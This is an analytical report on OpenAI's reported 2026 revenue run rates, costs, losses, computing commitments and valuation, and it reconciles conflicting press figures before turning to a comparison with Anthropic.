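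A run rate is supposed to describe current sales, so it's odd that the August figure includes revenue lost in April. Whoever calculated it may have wanted a fair comparison with the end of 2025, when the Azure money was still coming in. Bloomberg's sources made that comparison, saying the rate had roughly doubled. Counting Azure on both dates makes the growth rate more meaningful, but it means the $40 billion figure overstates what OpenAI was earning in August.

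The change in the agreement affects who records the revenue and is little evidence about demand, so Azure customers may be using OpenAI's models as much as ever. That would be little comfort to someone valuing the shares, because shareholders have a claim only on the money that reaches OpenAI.

The Azure explanation comes from one unnamed person who was correcting other unnamed people. It is still fairly credible, because that person described a specific error, and the growth rates OpenAI's executives gave also suggest that $40 billion was somewhat too high.

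### The $70 billion report

The reported run rate jumped again on September 29, when Mills wrote that it was nearing $70 billion, citing people familiar with OpenAI's finances. They said it had grown by more than 70% since the start of the third quarter, and that revenue from businesses had grown by more than 100%. OpenAI had also added more consumer revenue in that quarter than in all of 2025.

On October 8 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI's run rate at the end of September was approaching $50 billion, about $20 billion less than Axios and others had reported. A source told Reuters the same day that OpenAI had given investors this figure. Nobody suggested that OpenAI's annual sales had fallen that much in nine days, so the $70 billion figure must have been wrong or counted something else. News outlets then published several explanations for the difference, and they don't all agree.

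News outlets disagree about whether the earlier, higher figure came from OpenAI. According to the Reuters story on KSL, OpenAI had indicated a rate approaching $70 billion to investors at a separate event. The Irish Times' *OpenAI tells investors revenue run rate is $20bn below earlier indication* (2026) also attributes the earlier figure to OpenAI. But a source familiar with the documents told CNN that it had not come from OpenAI, and the Financial Times attributed it to "attempts by OpenAI's own investors to produce a direct comparison" with Anthropic. Dina collected these accounts along with a more specific one from The Information, whose source traced the earlier reports to an estimate that a single investor made after Friar said the run rate had grown by 70% from the end of June to the end of September.

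The outlets also disagree about why the earlier figure was higher. Hindustan Times' *Why is OpenAI's annualized revenue $20 billion below earlier estimates?* (2026) attributed the gap to a miscalculation by investors. Axios, which first published the $70 billion figure, described a deliberate adjustment. Mills (2026), in *OpenAI annualized revenue $20 billion less than previously reported*, wrote that investors wanted a figure comparable with Anthropic's and had tried to "gross up" OpenAI's revenue to match. When a cloud company resells its models, Anthropic counts the customer's full payment, while OpenAI counts only its own share of certain partner sales. Both methods comply with US accounting standards.

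Some of these accounts are compatible. If Friar gave investors a growth rate at an event and one of them used it to calculate a dollar figure, someone who was there might remember that OpenAI had "indicated" $70 billion, and someone who had seen only the documents could honestly deny it. But OpenAI can't have both stated the figure outright and had nothing to do with it.

OpenAI had a reason to prefer the account in which an investor made the mistake, since giving investors an inflated number shortly before a listing would be serious. The sources who blamed investors were anonymous, and at least some of them may have been close to the company. The Information reported that OpenAI did not dispute the earlier figures, but restrictions on what a company can say before an IPO may at least partly explain that silence, so it doesn't prove that OpenAI was the source.

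### Testing the explanations

Grossing up OpenAI's revenue means adding back the part of customers' payments that its own method leaves out. That part would have to be $20 billion a year to raise the figure from $50 billion to $70 billion. Cloud companies' commissions alone could not account for all of it. Anthropic pays its cloud partners about 16% of the sales they make, and at that rate OpenAI's partners would have to sell $125 billion of its models a year, far more than OpenAI's entire revenue.

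The explanation works only if OpenAI leaves out some sales completely, which it may well do. It no longer receives the Azure revenue, and according to KSL it doesn't count sales through Amazon's and Google's clouds either. If customers were paying the three cloud companies a total of $20 billion a year for OpenAI's models, adding those payments would give $70 billion. That is possible, but $20 billion would be 40% of everything OpenAI counted itself, and neither Mills nor KSL gives a figure for these sales.

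The Information's account is easier to test because Friar's 70% can be combined with the other reported numbers. The results below are inferences from rounded figures, not numbers OpenAI has published.

If the run rate grew by 70% in the third quarter to about $50 billion, it began the quarter at about $29 billion (50 ÷ 1.7). Greg Brockman wrote in an August memo that growth in July was more than 20%, which would bring the rate to about $35 billion by the end of that month. Reaching $50 billion by the end of September would then require growth of about 19% a month in August and September. On these figures, growth in those two months was close to July's, and the two executives' statements are consistent.

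The inputs are a little vague. "Nearly $50 billion" could mean $48 billion, and "more than 20%" could mean 23%. Those values put the June figure between $28 billion and $29 billion and the July figure between $34 billion and $36 billion.

On this path the run rate would have been about $38 billion in mid-August. Bloomberg's "more than $40 billion" was therefore too high by at least $2 billion if it described early August, and by at least $5 billion if it described July. The Azure revenue could account for that gap. The August reports implied a June rate of $33 billion, but $29 billion better matches the company's reported second-quarter revenue of $6.7 billion, an average annual rate of $26.8 billion.

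An investor who applied Friar's 70% to August's $40 billion would get $68 billion (40 × 1.7), or "almost $70 billion". That would be wrong because the $40 billion included Azure revenue and was a mid-August figure, when half of the quarter's growth had already happened.

This is a plausible origin for the disputed number, and it doesn't depend on an unknown quantity of cloud sales. It remains unproven, since many wrong calculations would also give something close to 70. Both explanations could be partly true. An investor comparing OpenAI with Anthropic might have deliberately chosen the August figure because it included some revenue from a partner's sales, then applied Friar's growth rate to it.

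The August and September reports could not both be right unless they counted different things. The September report of 70% growth to almost $70 billion implies that the run rate was about $41 billion at the end of June. But Bloomberg had reported only slightly more than that in mid-August, after a month in which the rate had grown by a fifth.

The growth rates in the Axios story are better supported than the dollar figure. Forlini reported that OpenAI later told Fortune its enterprise run rate had doubled in the third quarter, which agrees with the claim about business sales. It is also consistent with 70% growth for the whole company. If we assume that businesses provided 40% of revenue at the end of June and their spending then doubled, revenue from everyone else must have grown by 50% to produce that total. Businesses would have provided 47% of revenue by the end of September, close to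 the half that OpenAI expected by the end of the year.

Landymore gives a lower growth figure, 50% between the second and third quarters, which may still be consistent with Friar's. Friar compared the end of June with the end of September. Comparing whole quarters also includes the slower months at the start of each, so it shows less growth when sales are speeding up.

### How a remark about July became $60 billion

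An earlier inflated figure had also come from one of Friar's growth statements. CNBC obtained part of a transcript of the late July staff meeting, where she said that OpenAI's ARR in July was ahead of the whole second quarter, and that the second quarter had also been good.

The remark is hard to interpret literally, because ARR is a level at one moment and a quarter is a period of time. It most sensibly means that OpenAI added more ARR in July than from April to June. 赵 also read it that way, but combined it with an unsourced estimate that ARR had risen by $17 billion during the second quarter, from $25 billion to $42 billion. If July alone had added at least that much again, ARR would have reached at least $59 billion by the end of the month, and the article accordingly reported that OpenAI was close to $60 billion.

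The estimate of $42 billion is almost certainly wrong. Adding $17 billion to $42 billion would mean growth of 40% in one month, about twice the rate Brockman gave staff. And if OpenAI's run rate had been near $60 billion at the end of July, it would have had to fall by about a third to be "more than $40 billion" two weeks later.

Friar's remark makes sense without the $42 billion figure. By the figures calculated above, the run rate rose from about $25 billion in the spring to $29 billion at the end of June, an increase of about $4 billion. It then rose by about $6 billion in July, to $35 billion. July therefore added more than the whole second quarter, but the second-quarter increase was only one-fourth of what the Chinese article assumed.

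The April-to-June quarter may also have been unusually easy to beat. OpenAI stopped receiving the Azure revenue around April. If the spring figure of $25 billion included that revenue, the company had to replace it before its total could grow, and an increase of $4 billion would understate how much new business it won that quarter. Friar's statement would still be true, but part of the contrast between the two periods would come from the change in the Microsoft agreement rather than from faster sales.

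Both times, someone applied a growth rate or comparison from Friar to a starting figure that was too high and published the result in dollars. Converting such statements to dollars requires a starting figure that they don't include, and the figures available in 2026 were poor.

### The run rate up to November 2026

The table lists the main figures reported for the end of 2025 and for 2026. The figures up to August probably include the Azure revenue and the later ones probably don't, so growth calculated between the two sets is approximate.

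| Date | Run rate | Reported by | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| End of 2025 | $21.4 billion | The Information, via RTÉ | Press report; Friar publicly confirmed a rate above $20 billion |
| February 2026 | More than $25 billion | The Information in March, via 赵 | Unnamed sources |
| Mid-August 2026 | More than $40 billion | Bloomberg, via PYMNTS | Unnamed sources; reportedly includes lapsed Azure revenue |
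| End of September 2026 | Almost $50 billion | Financial Times, via Dina; Reuters, via KSL | What OpenAI told investors, according to unnamed sources |
| End of September 2026, disputed | Almost $70 billion | Mills | An investor's estimate or a grossed-up figure, depending on the account |
| End of November 2026 | About $50 billion | Wall Street Journal, via Forlini | Unnamed sources |
| End of December 2026, forecast | $70 billion or more | Bloomberg, via Dina | What OpenAI told investors in funding talks, according to unnamed sources |

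According to the research group Epoch AI, OpenAI's run rate rose from $2 billion at the end of 2023 to $13 billion in August 2025, growing 3.2 times a year. Epoch AI correctly projected that it would pass $20 billion by the end of 2025. The group relied on executives' statements and press reports, and warned that companies may misstate their performance, deliberately or through different accounting practices. That warning applies at least as much to the figures for 2026.

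Growing at the same rate from $21.4 billion at the end of 2025, OpenAI would reach about $38 billion at the end of June 2026, $51 billion at the end of September and $68 billion at the end of December. It was well behind that trend in the middle of the year, at about $29 billion, but had caught up almost exactly by the end of September.

The forecast of $70 billion or more for December became public on October 9, one day after the Financial Times had cut the September figure to $50 billion. OpenAI had shared the forecast with investors during funding talks, and the sources said that most of the growth would come from businesses. Rao's article for the news site Semafor, *OpenAI tries to reassure investors with annualized revenue target* (2026), presented the forecast as an attempt to calm investors. Because it matched the discredited September figure, readers who see "$70 billion" in an article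 about OpenAI have to check which of the two it refers to.

The forecast was ambitious, requiring OpenAI to grow by 40% in three months, or about 12% a month. But the company had grown faster in the previous quarter, by 19% a month, and the forecast was roughly in line with the old trend.

OpenAI's run rate was about $50 billion at the end of November, unchanged from two months earlier and about 20% below what the company had expected internally, according to the Wall Street Journal's sources. They blamed the shortfall at least partly on the poor reception of GPT-6.2, a new model. Neither individuals nor businesses had increased their spending as much as OpenAI had hoped, 박 wrote.

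If $50 billion was 20% below OpenAI's internal target, the target was about $62.5 billion. Steady growth from $50 billion at the end of September to $70 billion at the end of December would reach almost exactly that amount at the end of November, so the internal target and the forecast given to investors were probably the same plan. To reach $70 billion, OpenAI would have to grow by 40% in December alone, twice as fast as in its best reported month of the year.

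Neither July's 20% growth nor two months without growth is enough to show whether demand will keep rising or has peaked. The November figure is also a round number from anonymous sources, so the run rate could have grown modestly or fallen slightly.

The series allows a rough estimate of OpenAI's actual revenue in 2026. At an average run rate of $24 billion, the first quarter would have brought in about $6 billion. Adding the reported second quarter, about $10.6 billion for the third, and $12.5 billion for the fourth if the run rate stayed flat gives a total of roughly $36 billion. Four months after the headlines about $40 billion, OpenAI was therefore probably on course for less than that in revenue for the year. To reach $40 billion, it would have needed an average run rate of about $67 billion from October to December.

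## Costs, losses and computing commitments behind the revenue

OpenAI took in $13.07 billion in 2025 and spent $34 billion. Both figures come from audited accounts for the full year, so they don't have the run rate's problems. The blogger Zitron published the main figures from those accounts in June 2026, in *OpenAI Losses Increased Nearly 8X in 2025, With Spending Hitting $34 Billion*, after the Financial Times had independently verified them. In *OpenAI’s balance sheet remains the most mysterious—and consequential—in business*, Garfinkle (2026) reserved judgment on leaked figures until OpenAI publishes its own. That caution is reasonable, but no firmer figures for the company's costs are public.

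| | 2024 | 2025 | Per dollar of 2025 revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $3.70 billion | $13.07 billion | $1.00 |
| Cost of revenue | $2.65 billion | $7.50 billion | $0.57 |
| Research and development | $7.81 billion | $19.18 billion | $1.47 |
| Sales and marketing | $1.11 billion | $5.73 billion | $0.44 |
| General and administrative | $0.91 billion | $1.57 billion | $0.12 |
| Operating loss | $8.78 billion | $20.92 billion | $1.60 |

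### Running the models

Cost of revenue is what a company spends to deliver its products and services. For OpenAI, most of it is probably inference, the computing a model does each time someone uses it. A conventional software company can add a customer almost for free, but every ChatGPT answer uses chips and electricity, whether or not the user pays. TechSpot put ChatGPT's weekly users at more than 900 million and its paying subscribers at about 50 million, or roughly one in 18.

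Gross margin is the share of revenue left after these costs. OpenAI's rose from 28% in 2024 to 43% in 2025, according to the audited figures. But The Decoder's *OpenAI adds $111 billion to its cash burn forecast*, which summarizes internal documents that The Information obtained, reports that OpenAI's "adjusted" gross margin fell from 40% to 33%, against a target of 46%. Inference costs had quadrupled, partly because OpenAI had to buy expensive computing capacity at short notice when demand was higher than it expected.

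The two margins moved in opposite directions, so they can't include the same costs. The difference may be the computing used by free ChatGPT users, which a company could count either as a cost of delivering its product or as marketing, since free users are potential subscribers. OpenAI's sales and marketing expense rose fivefold in 2025 and included $527 million of charges from Microsoft, some of which may have been for this computing. This is only a guess, because OpenAI has not published how it classifies the computing.

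OpenAI also uses a more flattering measure internally, the compute margin, which subtracts only the cost of running models for paying users. Fortune (2025), citing The Information, reported that this margin reached 70% in October 2025, up from 52% at the end of 2024. At 70%, OpenAI spends 30 cents on computing for paying users for every dollar they pay. Much of the other 70 cents goes toward serving people who use ChatGPT for free.

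OpenAI pays Microsoft a share of its revenue, which it records as an expense. The renegotiated agreement caps these payments and ends them in 2030, according to Sacra, a research firm that covers private companies. For some sales through cloud companies, OpenAI counts only its own share as revenue, so the partners' share doesn't appear among its costs.

### Research, marketing and staff

OpenAI spent $19.18 billion on research and development in 2025, more than its revenue that year. Of that, $10.59 billion went to Microsoft, and Zitron believes most of it paid for training models. Across all categories, OpenAI spent $17.2 billion with Microsoft, about half of its total costs.

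OpenAI has to pay for training before a model earns anything, and the cost doesn't depend on how many people later use the model. US accounting rules generally require companies to record research spending as an expense immediately. OpenAI's reported results will therefore look worse in a year when it trains a much larger model, even if that model later earns the money back.

Every line of the table includes staff costs. OpenAI pays employees partly in shares, which uses no cash but dilutes the other shareholders. It's also hard to decide which line an employee belongs on. Epoch AI estimated that while GPT-5 was OpenAI's main model, the company spent $4 billion on inference for free and paying users, $1 billion on staff and $0.5 billion on sales and marketing. It guessed that 40% of stock pay went to running models rather than research, the same fraction as for computing. A different guess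 would change the gross margin but not the total loss.

### Operating loss, net loss and cash burn

The operating loss of $20.92 billion is revenue minus all the costs in the table. OpenAI often gives investors an adjusted operating loss instead, which is always smaller because it leaves out share-based pay and possibly other items.

The net loss also counts interest and changes in the value of financial obligations. It was $60.35 billion in 2025, mainly because of a $41.55 billion charge for changes in the value of warrants and other rights to obtain shares. When these rights become more valuable, the company records a loss but pays out no cash. OpenAI attributed $21.82 billion of the net loss to other holders, leaving the $38.53 billion in Zitron's report.

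Cash burn is the amount by which a company's cash spending exceeds the cash its business brings in. The Decoder put OpenAI's at $8 billion in 2025, far below its operating loss. Share-based pay, unpaid bills and customers' advance payments each explain part of the gap. The unpaid bills, which included $3.64 billion owed to Microsoft at the end of the year, only postpone the burn. Nobody has published a full reconciliation, so it's unclear how much of the gap is lasting.

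Excluding a one-time accounting adjustment of $41.55 billion, OpenAI's 2025 loss falls from $60.35 billion to $18.8 billion. TechSpot wrote that the loss without the adjustment was closer to $8 billion, but that figure appears to be the company's cash burn.

### The first three quarters of 2026

OpenAI's revenue rose 18%, from $5.7 billion in the first quarter of 2026 to $6.7 billion in the second. Berber Jin and Corrie Driebusch of The Wall Street Journal reported that the second-quarter figures disappointed some shareholders, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic’s revenue passed OpenAI’s for the first time last quarter*. In the third quarter, revenue rose almost 50% to $10 billion, its first quarter at that level, according to Dina (2026) in *OpenAI revenue hits $10bn a quarter as its adjusted losses widen*, citing The Information, Bloomberg and the Journal.

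| | Q1 2026 | Q2 2026 | Q3 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $5.7 billion | $6.7 billion | $10.0 billion |
| Adjusted operating loss | $7.0 billion* | $10.1 billion | $10.9 billion |
| Share-based pay | $2.3 billion | $2.2 billion* | $2.6 billion |
| Operating loss | $9.3 billion | $12.3 billion | $13.5 billion* |
| Operating loss per dollar of revenue | $1.63* | $1.84* | $1.35* |
| Cash burn | $3.7 billion | No figure reported | No figure reported |

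The starred figures are calculated from the reported ones, on the assumption that share-based pay is the only large item the adjusted loss leaves out. First-quarter data is consistent with that assumption. The Decoder's *OpenAI burned through $1.22 per dollar earned* gives an adjusted margin of −122%, or a loss of about $7 billion on $5.7 billion of revenue, and subtracting share-based pay from the operating loss gives the same result. The third-quarter figure for share-based pay comes from the Wall Street Journal, via 金融界's *OpenAI季度营收暴增近50%至百亿美元，但亏损仍在扩大* (2026).

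OpenAI made an operating loss of about $35 billion on revenue of $22.4 billion in the first nine months of the year. That loss was already two-thirds larger than the loss for all of 2025. However, the loss per dollar of revenue was smaller in the third quarter than in either of the first two.

OpenAI's adjusted costs, calculated by adding its adjusted loss to its revenue, rose from $12.7 billion in the first quarter to $16.8 billion in the second and $20.9 billion in the third, an increase of about $4.1 billion each quarter. Revenue grew by $1 billion in the second quarter and $3.3 billion in the third. The improvement in the third quarter therefore came entirely from faster revenue growth.

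This makes the flat run rate of October and November more worrying. If fourth-quarter revenue is about $12.5 billion and costs rise by another $4.1 billion, the adjusted loss will also be about $12.5 billion. That would be a record in dollars, though slightly smaller per dollar of revenue than in the third quarter. Revenue for the year would be about $35 billion, a little below the $36 billion estimated from run rates alone but well above the $30 billion OpenAI forecast early in the year.

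Cash is less of an immediate problem. OpenAI held more than $73 billion in cash and securities at the end of March, up from $40 billion in December. The increase came from new funding rather than earnings, as The Next Web's *OpenAI burned $3.7bn in the first quarter, The Information reports* pointed out. At a burn rate of $3.7 billion a quarter, the money would last almost five years. But OpenAI forecast early in the year that it would burn $25 billion in 2026 and $57 billion in 2027. On that path the March cash would run out before the end of 2027 unless the company raised more, which it has since been doing.

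### The $600 billion computing plan

Most of OpenAI's computing bill is still to come. Ghaffary (2026), in *OpenAI forecasts its revenue will top $280 billion in 2030*, reported for Bloomberg that in February 2026 the company was telling investors it planned to spend about $600 billion on computing by 2030. That would average $120 billion a year, about three and a half times its total spending in 2025. OpenAI had earlier spoken of commitments of more than $1.4 trillion "in the coming years". That figure had no end date, so the plan to 2030 isn't necessarily a cut of $800 billion.

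The February figure was already somewhat low. Forecasts that The Decoder described at about the same time put spending on training and running models at $665 billion through 2030, including nearly $440 billion for training. By July, the total had risen to $856 billion in an investor presentation, according to Stan (2026), in *OpenAI said $600bn for compute. July's deck says $856bn*. These figures are all targets, which OpenAI can change at any time and evidently does.

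Computing contracts, which typically run for five to eight years, are harder to change. 杨 (2026) reported in *伯恩斯坦：OpenAI 至 2030 年算力基础设施支出或达 6140 亿美元* that in November the Bernstein analyst Mark Moerdler added up OpenAI's disclosed agreements and estimated that they would cost $614 billion by 2030. The Wall Street Journal had earlier put the figure at $750 billion. The largest agreements are with Oracle (about $300 billion), Microsoft ($250 billion) and Amazon ($138 billion). If Moerdler is right, about $240 billion of the $856 billion in the July presentation was not covered by a disclosed contract.

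OpenAI does not yet owe even the contracted $614 billion, because suppliers deliver the capacity in batches and charges begin as each data center starts operating. Moerdler expects annual spending to peak at $184 billion in 2031, after the period that most of the publicized totals cover. Construction delays, cancelled projects and changes in hardware purchases could reduce or postpone the spending. Some of the publicized totals are also maximums. OpenAI's agreement with CoreWeave, which rents out AI chips, is worth up to $22.4 billion but doesn't guarantee CoreWeave that much.

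The most important unknown for a shareholder is how much OpenAI must pay for computing capacity it turns out not to need. The public descriptions of its contracts don't make this clear. Suppose a company expects revenue of $100 billion, computing costs of $70 billion and other costs of $20 billion, for a profit of $10 billion. If revenue is 20% lower and the company still has to pay for all the computing, it loses $10 billion. If it can cut its computing costs by 20% as well, it still makes $4 billion.

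Fixed contracts also weaken a common defense of OpenAI's losses, that it could become profitable by training fewer models. If it trained fewer, it would still owe the rent on the chips. It would have to use them to serve customers, pass them on to someone else or leave them idle.

OpenAI should be able to pass on its computing commitments fairly easily for now, because AI chips are scarce. CoreWeave's chief executive said in August that rental prices for the newest Nvidia chips were "setting new highs", Fortune (2026) reported, and even older chips were renting at prices last seen years before. But OpenAI would most likely want to shed capacity if demand for AI was weaker than expected. Other AI companies would probably be doing the same, and rental prices would fall.

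The suppliers are exposed to this risk as well. On October 8, when the Financial Times published its lower run-rate figure, CoreWeave's shares fell by 8% during the day, Oracle's by 6% and Nvidia's by 3% (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026, *Adding It Up*). The report may not have caused these falls, but the timing suggests that investors think these companies' future sales depend partly on OpenAI's. In November, after raising $20 billion, Oracle insisted that its OpenAI contract was fully funded (Dina, 2026, *Oracle says its OpenAI contract is fully funded after its $20bn raise*). That presumably means Oracle has the money to build the data centers, but it doesn't show that OpenAI will have the money to rent them.

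### HSBC's funding gap

In November 2025, the bank HSBC projected that OpenAI's cumulative free cash flow, the cash left after running costs and investment, would still be negative in 2030, leaving a $207 billion gap to fill with debt or other new money (Fortune, 2025). HSBC noted that OpenAI had just signed agreements worth $250 billion with Microsoft and $38 billion with Amazon without receiving new capital in return.

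Since then OpenAI has raised $122 billion, more than half of HSBC's gap, and its revenue has exceeded its own forecast. But its expected costs have also grown. The Amazon agreement went from $38 billion to Bernstein's figure of $138 billion. In the autumn of 2025 OpenAI expected to burn $107 billion from 2026 to 2029, and a few months later it raised that to $218 billion. In September 2026 the Financial Times reported a projection of $278 billion for 2026 to 2030, according to Sacra. Stan calls the $278 billion an improvement, but it isn't one over the forecast from early in the year, so Stan must be comparing it with another projection.

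HSBC's estimate can be roughly updated. OpenAI had about $40 billion at the end of 2025 and raised $122 billion in the March round. If it burns $278 billion by the end of 2030, as it projects, it will need about $116 billion more, excluding any reserve. This figure isn't directly comparable with HSBC's, because the bank made its own assumptions about sales and costs, but it suggests that the gap has narrowed and is still larger than the amount raised in any IPO in history.

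### The price cuts of summer 2026

By the summer, Chinese companies such as DeepSeek and Moonshot were undercutting OpenAI, and American businesses including DoorDash and Airbnb had started using Chinese models to reduce their AI bills. At the end of July, OpenAI cut the price of GPT-5.6 Luna by 80% and GPT-5.6 Terra by 20%, but left the price of its flagship model, Sol, unchanged. Prices for leading American models had fallen by almost a quarter within about a month, according to an index cited in Benzinga's *OpenAI Annualized Revenue Tops $40 Billion Ahead of $1 Trillion IPO Push*.

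After a 25% price cut, usage has to grow by a third to keep revenue level (1 ÷ 0.75 = 1.33), but the extra usage costs money to serve. If OpenAI sold 100 units of usage for $100, serving them would cost about $60, based on the 39% gross margin it reported for the first quarter of 2026.

| | Units used | Revenue | Serving cost | Left over |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the cut | 100 | $100 | $60 | $40 |
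| Price down 25%, usage up by a third | 133 | $100 | $80 | $20 |
| The same, with serving 20% cheaper | 133 | $100 | $64 | $36 |
| Usage needed to get back to $40 at the old serving cost | 267 | $200 | $160 | $40 |
| Usage needed to get back to $40 with serving 20% cheaper | 148 | $111 | $71 | $40 |

Revenue can therefore stay level while the money left for research, marketing and everything else halves. To make up for the cut through volume alone, usage would have to reach more than two and a half times its old level. Lower serving costs help a great deal, and the 20% reduction in the example is OpenAI's own figure for GPT-5.6, according to Benzinga. For simplicity, the example treats the whole serving cost as proportional to paid usage, although some of it goes on free users.

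Luna's 80% price cut is more extreme. Usage has to grow fivefold to keep its revenue level, and OpenAI makes money on each sale only if serving it costs less than a fifth of the old price. Luna's margins may have been high enough before the cut for it to remain profitable. OpenAI may also be accepting thin margins or losses to keep customers from switching to Chinese models.

Early data suggest that customers responded strongly to the price cuts. TD Cowen analysts found that on OpenRouter, a marketplace where developers buy access to many companies' models, usage rose roughly 14-fold for Luna and about fivefold for Terra. They estimated that revenue rose by 34% for Luna and 45% for Terra compared with the previous seven days. These numbers don't fit together well, since fourteen times Luna's usage at a fifth of the price should nearly triple its revenue. Perhaps the usage figures compare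 a peak with an average, or much of the new usage was of a kind that OpenAI sells at a discount. OpenRouter's customers can also switch models within minutes, so they probably react to prices more than a large company with an annual contract does.

OpenAI's own results are better evidence. Its revenue grew by almost half in the quarter of the price cuts, and its loss per dollar of revenue shrank. But new models and agents also came out that quarter, and their effect can't be separated from that of the lower prices.

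### Whether growth will bring profit

Optimists point out that OpenAI's costs have grown more slowly than its sales over the longer run. It spent $3.37 for every dollar of revenue in 2024, $2.60 in 2025 and about $2.35 in the third quarter of 2026. Research spending fell from 211% of revenue in 2024 to 147% in 2025, as expected if the cost of training a model is spread over more customers. Gross margin also improved, from 33% to 39% in the first quarter, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI tripled revenue to $5.7 billion in Q1*. The cost of serving each answer is falling, the revenue payments to Microsoft have an end date, and OpenAI has closed expensive side projects such as its Sora video model.

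OpenAI has repeatedly underestimated its costs. Early in 2025 it expected to burn $11 billion in 2028. By the third quarter of 2025 it had raised that forecast to $47 billion, and in early 2026 to $85 billion. Expected revenue rose too, so some of the extra spending was a response to success. *OpenAI says it plans to report stunning annual losses through 2028* (Smith, 2025) described documents that already forecast profits in 2030, and OpenAI still gives that year. Because the expected losses before then have grown, more of the improvement now has to come just before 2030.

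OpenAI's computing costs are also not certain to fall. The company can get more answers out of each chip, but chip rental prices were rising in 2026. Even if costs fall, competition may force OpenAI to pass the savings on to customers, as happened with the summer's price cuts. In its long-term forecasts, OpenAI now assumes gross margins of 52% to 67%, after previously aiming for 70% by 2029.

The disagreement over whether OpenAI can become profitable is mostly about the cost of training. If it could hold research spending steady for a few years, ordinary growth would probably make it profitable. In the first quarter of 2026, its costs excluding share-based pay and the cost of serving customers were roughly $9.2 billion. To cover them, it would have needed quarterly revenue of about $24 billion at a gross margin of 39%, or about $15 billion at 60%. Its quarterly revenue had reached $10 billion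 two quarters later.

OpenAI competes by releasing better models, and customers can leave when a rival's are better or cheaper. It planned to raise its training budget from $32 billion in 2026 to around $65 billion in 2027, an increase of about $8 billion a quarter. Even at a 60% margin, covering that increase would take another $14 billion of quarterly revenue, which is more than OpenAI's total sales in the third quarter of 2026.

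## From revenue to a trillion-dollar valuation, and the comparison with Anthropic

Investors usually value an established company by its profits. OpenAI has none and doesn't forecast any until 2030, so investors have to start from its sales. The usual tool is the revenue multiple, a company's valuation divided by its annual revenue. At a multiple of 20, a buyer pays $20 for every dollar of yearly sales and hopes the company will eventually keep enough of that revenue as profit.

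### One price, several multiples

The table divides three possible prices for OpenAI by four measures of its revenue.

| Valuation | 2025 revenue ($13.07 billion) | Run rate of $40 billion | Run rate of $50 billion | 2030 forecast ($280 billion) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $852 billion | 65 | 21 | 17 | 3.0 |
| $1 trillion | 77 | 25 | 20 | 3.6 |
| $1.25 trillion | 96 | 31 | 25 | 4.5 |

OpenAI's $852 billion valuation is 65 times its 2025 revenue but only 21 times the run rate reported in August 2026. The two multiples differ so much because OpenAI was a much smaller company for most of 2025. For a business growing by 5% a year, they would be almost the same.

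The price and the revenue should also come from the same date. The $852 billion valuation comes from the March funding round, when OpenAI's run rate was a little over $25 billion, so investors paid about 34 times the run rate at that time. At the same multiple, a run rate of $40 billion would make the company worth $1.36 trillion. A leaked revenue figure can therefore support a much higher price even if no investor has become more optimistic.

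A high multiple also magnifies errors in the revenue figure. At 25 times revenue, overstating the run rate by $1 billion adds $25 billion to the valuation. The $20 billion disagreement in October about OpenAI's September run rate amounted to a $500 billion difference in valuation. Even the lapsed Azure revenue in the August figure, which was probably at least $2 billion, would add $50 billion or more.

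The basic argument for paying a high multiple of revenue is that the multiple falls quickly if the company keeps growing. If OpenAI's valuation stayed at $852 billion and its revenue doubled every year from $40 billion, the multiple would fall from 21 to 11 after one year and to about 5 after two. But even a low multiple is expensive if the company never makes a profit.

### What would justify the price

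Growth, profit margins and risk can be combined in a simple calculation:

value today = (future revenue × profit margin × price per dollar of profit) ÷ (1 + required return)^years

OpenAI told investors in February 2026 that its revenue would exceed $280 billion in 2030, as Ghaffary reported. If revenue reaches $280 billion and OpenAI keeps 20% of it as profit after tax, it will earn $56 billion that year. If investors pay $25 for each dollar of yearly profit, the company will be worth $1.4 trillion at the end of 2030. An investor who wants a return of 12% a year for taking the risk would pay about $890 billion for it at the end of 2026.

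Only the revenue figure comes from OpenAI. The other inputs are illustrative, and changing any one of them changes the answer a great deal.

| Assumption changed | Value at the end of 2026 |
|---|---|
| None | $890 billion |
| Profit margin of 10% | $445 billion |
| Profit margin of 30% | $1.33 trillion |
| Revenue of $140 billion in 2030 | $445 billion |
| $15 per dollar of profit | $534 billion |
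| Required return of 20% a year | $675 billion |

The $852 billion valuation is therefore roughly what OpenAI would be worth if it met its revenue forecast and became comfortably profitable by 2030. To justify $1.25 trillion on the same assumptions, it would also need a 28% profit margin.

A margin of 20% in 2030 already seems generous, since OpenAI expects its first profit that year. To reach it with a gross margin of 60%, which is within its current forecast range, OpenAI would have to keep research, marketing, administration and taxes to 40% of revenue. In 2025 those costs came to 203% of revenue, before any tax.

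The calculation also leaves out the shares OpenAI will probably issue before 2030. The company may need about $116 billion more by then, judging from its own cash forecasts. If it raised that money at a valuation of $1 trillion, the new investors would own about 10% of the company, and the existing shares would be worth about $800 billion instead of $890 billion.

The forecast may also be too high, because a company's forecast is a plan and tends to be better than the average of the possible outcomes. If there is a one-in-three chance that OpenAI reaches only half of the $280 billion, the average value falls to about $740 billion. An investor could instead account for this risk by demanding a higher return, but doing both would count it twice.

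### The forecast for 2030

To increase its revenue from $13.07 billion in 2025 to $280 billion in 2030, OpenAI would have to grow by an average of about 85% a year. At that rate, its 2026 revenue would be $24 billion. It was on course for about $35 billion, after which it would need to grow by about 68% a year through 2030.

That would be a sharp slowdown for a company whose revenue rose by about 250% in 2025 and was on course to rise by almost 170% in 2026. OpenAI was also beating the $30 billion it had forecast for 2026, which makes the longer-term forecast a little more believable.

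But the same growth rate is harder to sustain as a company gets larger. At 68% a year, OpenAI would have to add about $113 billion of revenue in 2030 alone, almost nine times its 2025 revenue, while rivals cut prices. If the run rate stayed flat through 2027, as it did in October and November 2026, revenue that year would be only $50 billion, and OpenAI would then have to grow 78% a year for three years to meet the forecast. One such year would make the forecast much less likely, though not impossible.

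### Gross and net revenue

Anthropic is the obvious comparison for OpenAI because it sells similar models to many of the same customers and now trades on a stock exchange. Its run rate passed $47 billion in May 2026, according to Fortune (2026). Sacra's company profile, *Anthropic*, put the rate at $65 billion in July and estimated that it reached $80 billion at the end of October.

The two companies annualize recent sales in similar ways, according to Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI's revenue chasm, explained* (2026). The main difference is how they record sales through partners, a difference that also came up in the October dispute. Customers can buy Anthropic's Claude models directly or through the cloud services of Amazon, Google and Microsoft, and a cloud company keeps part of what its customers pay.

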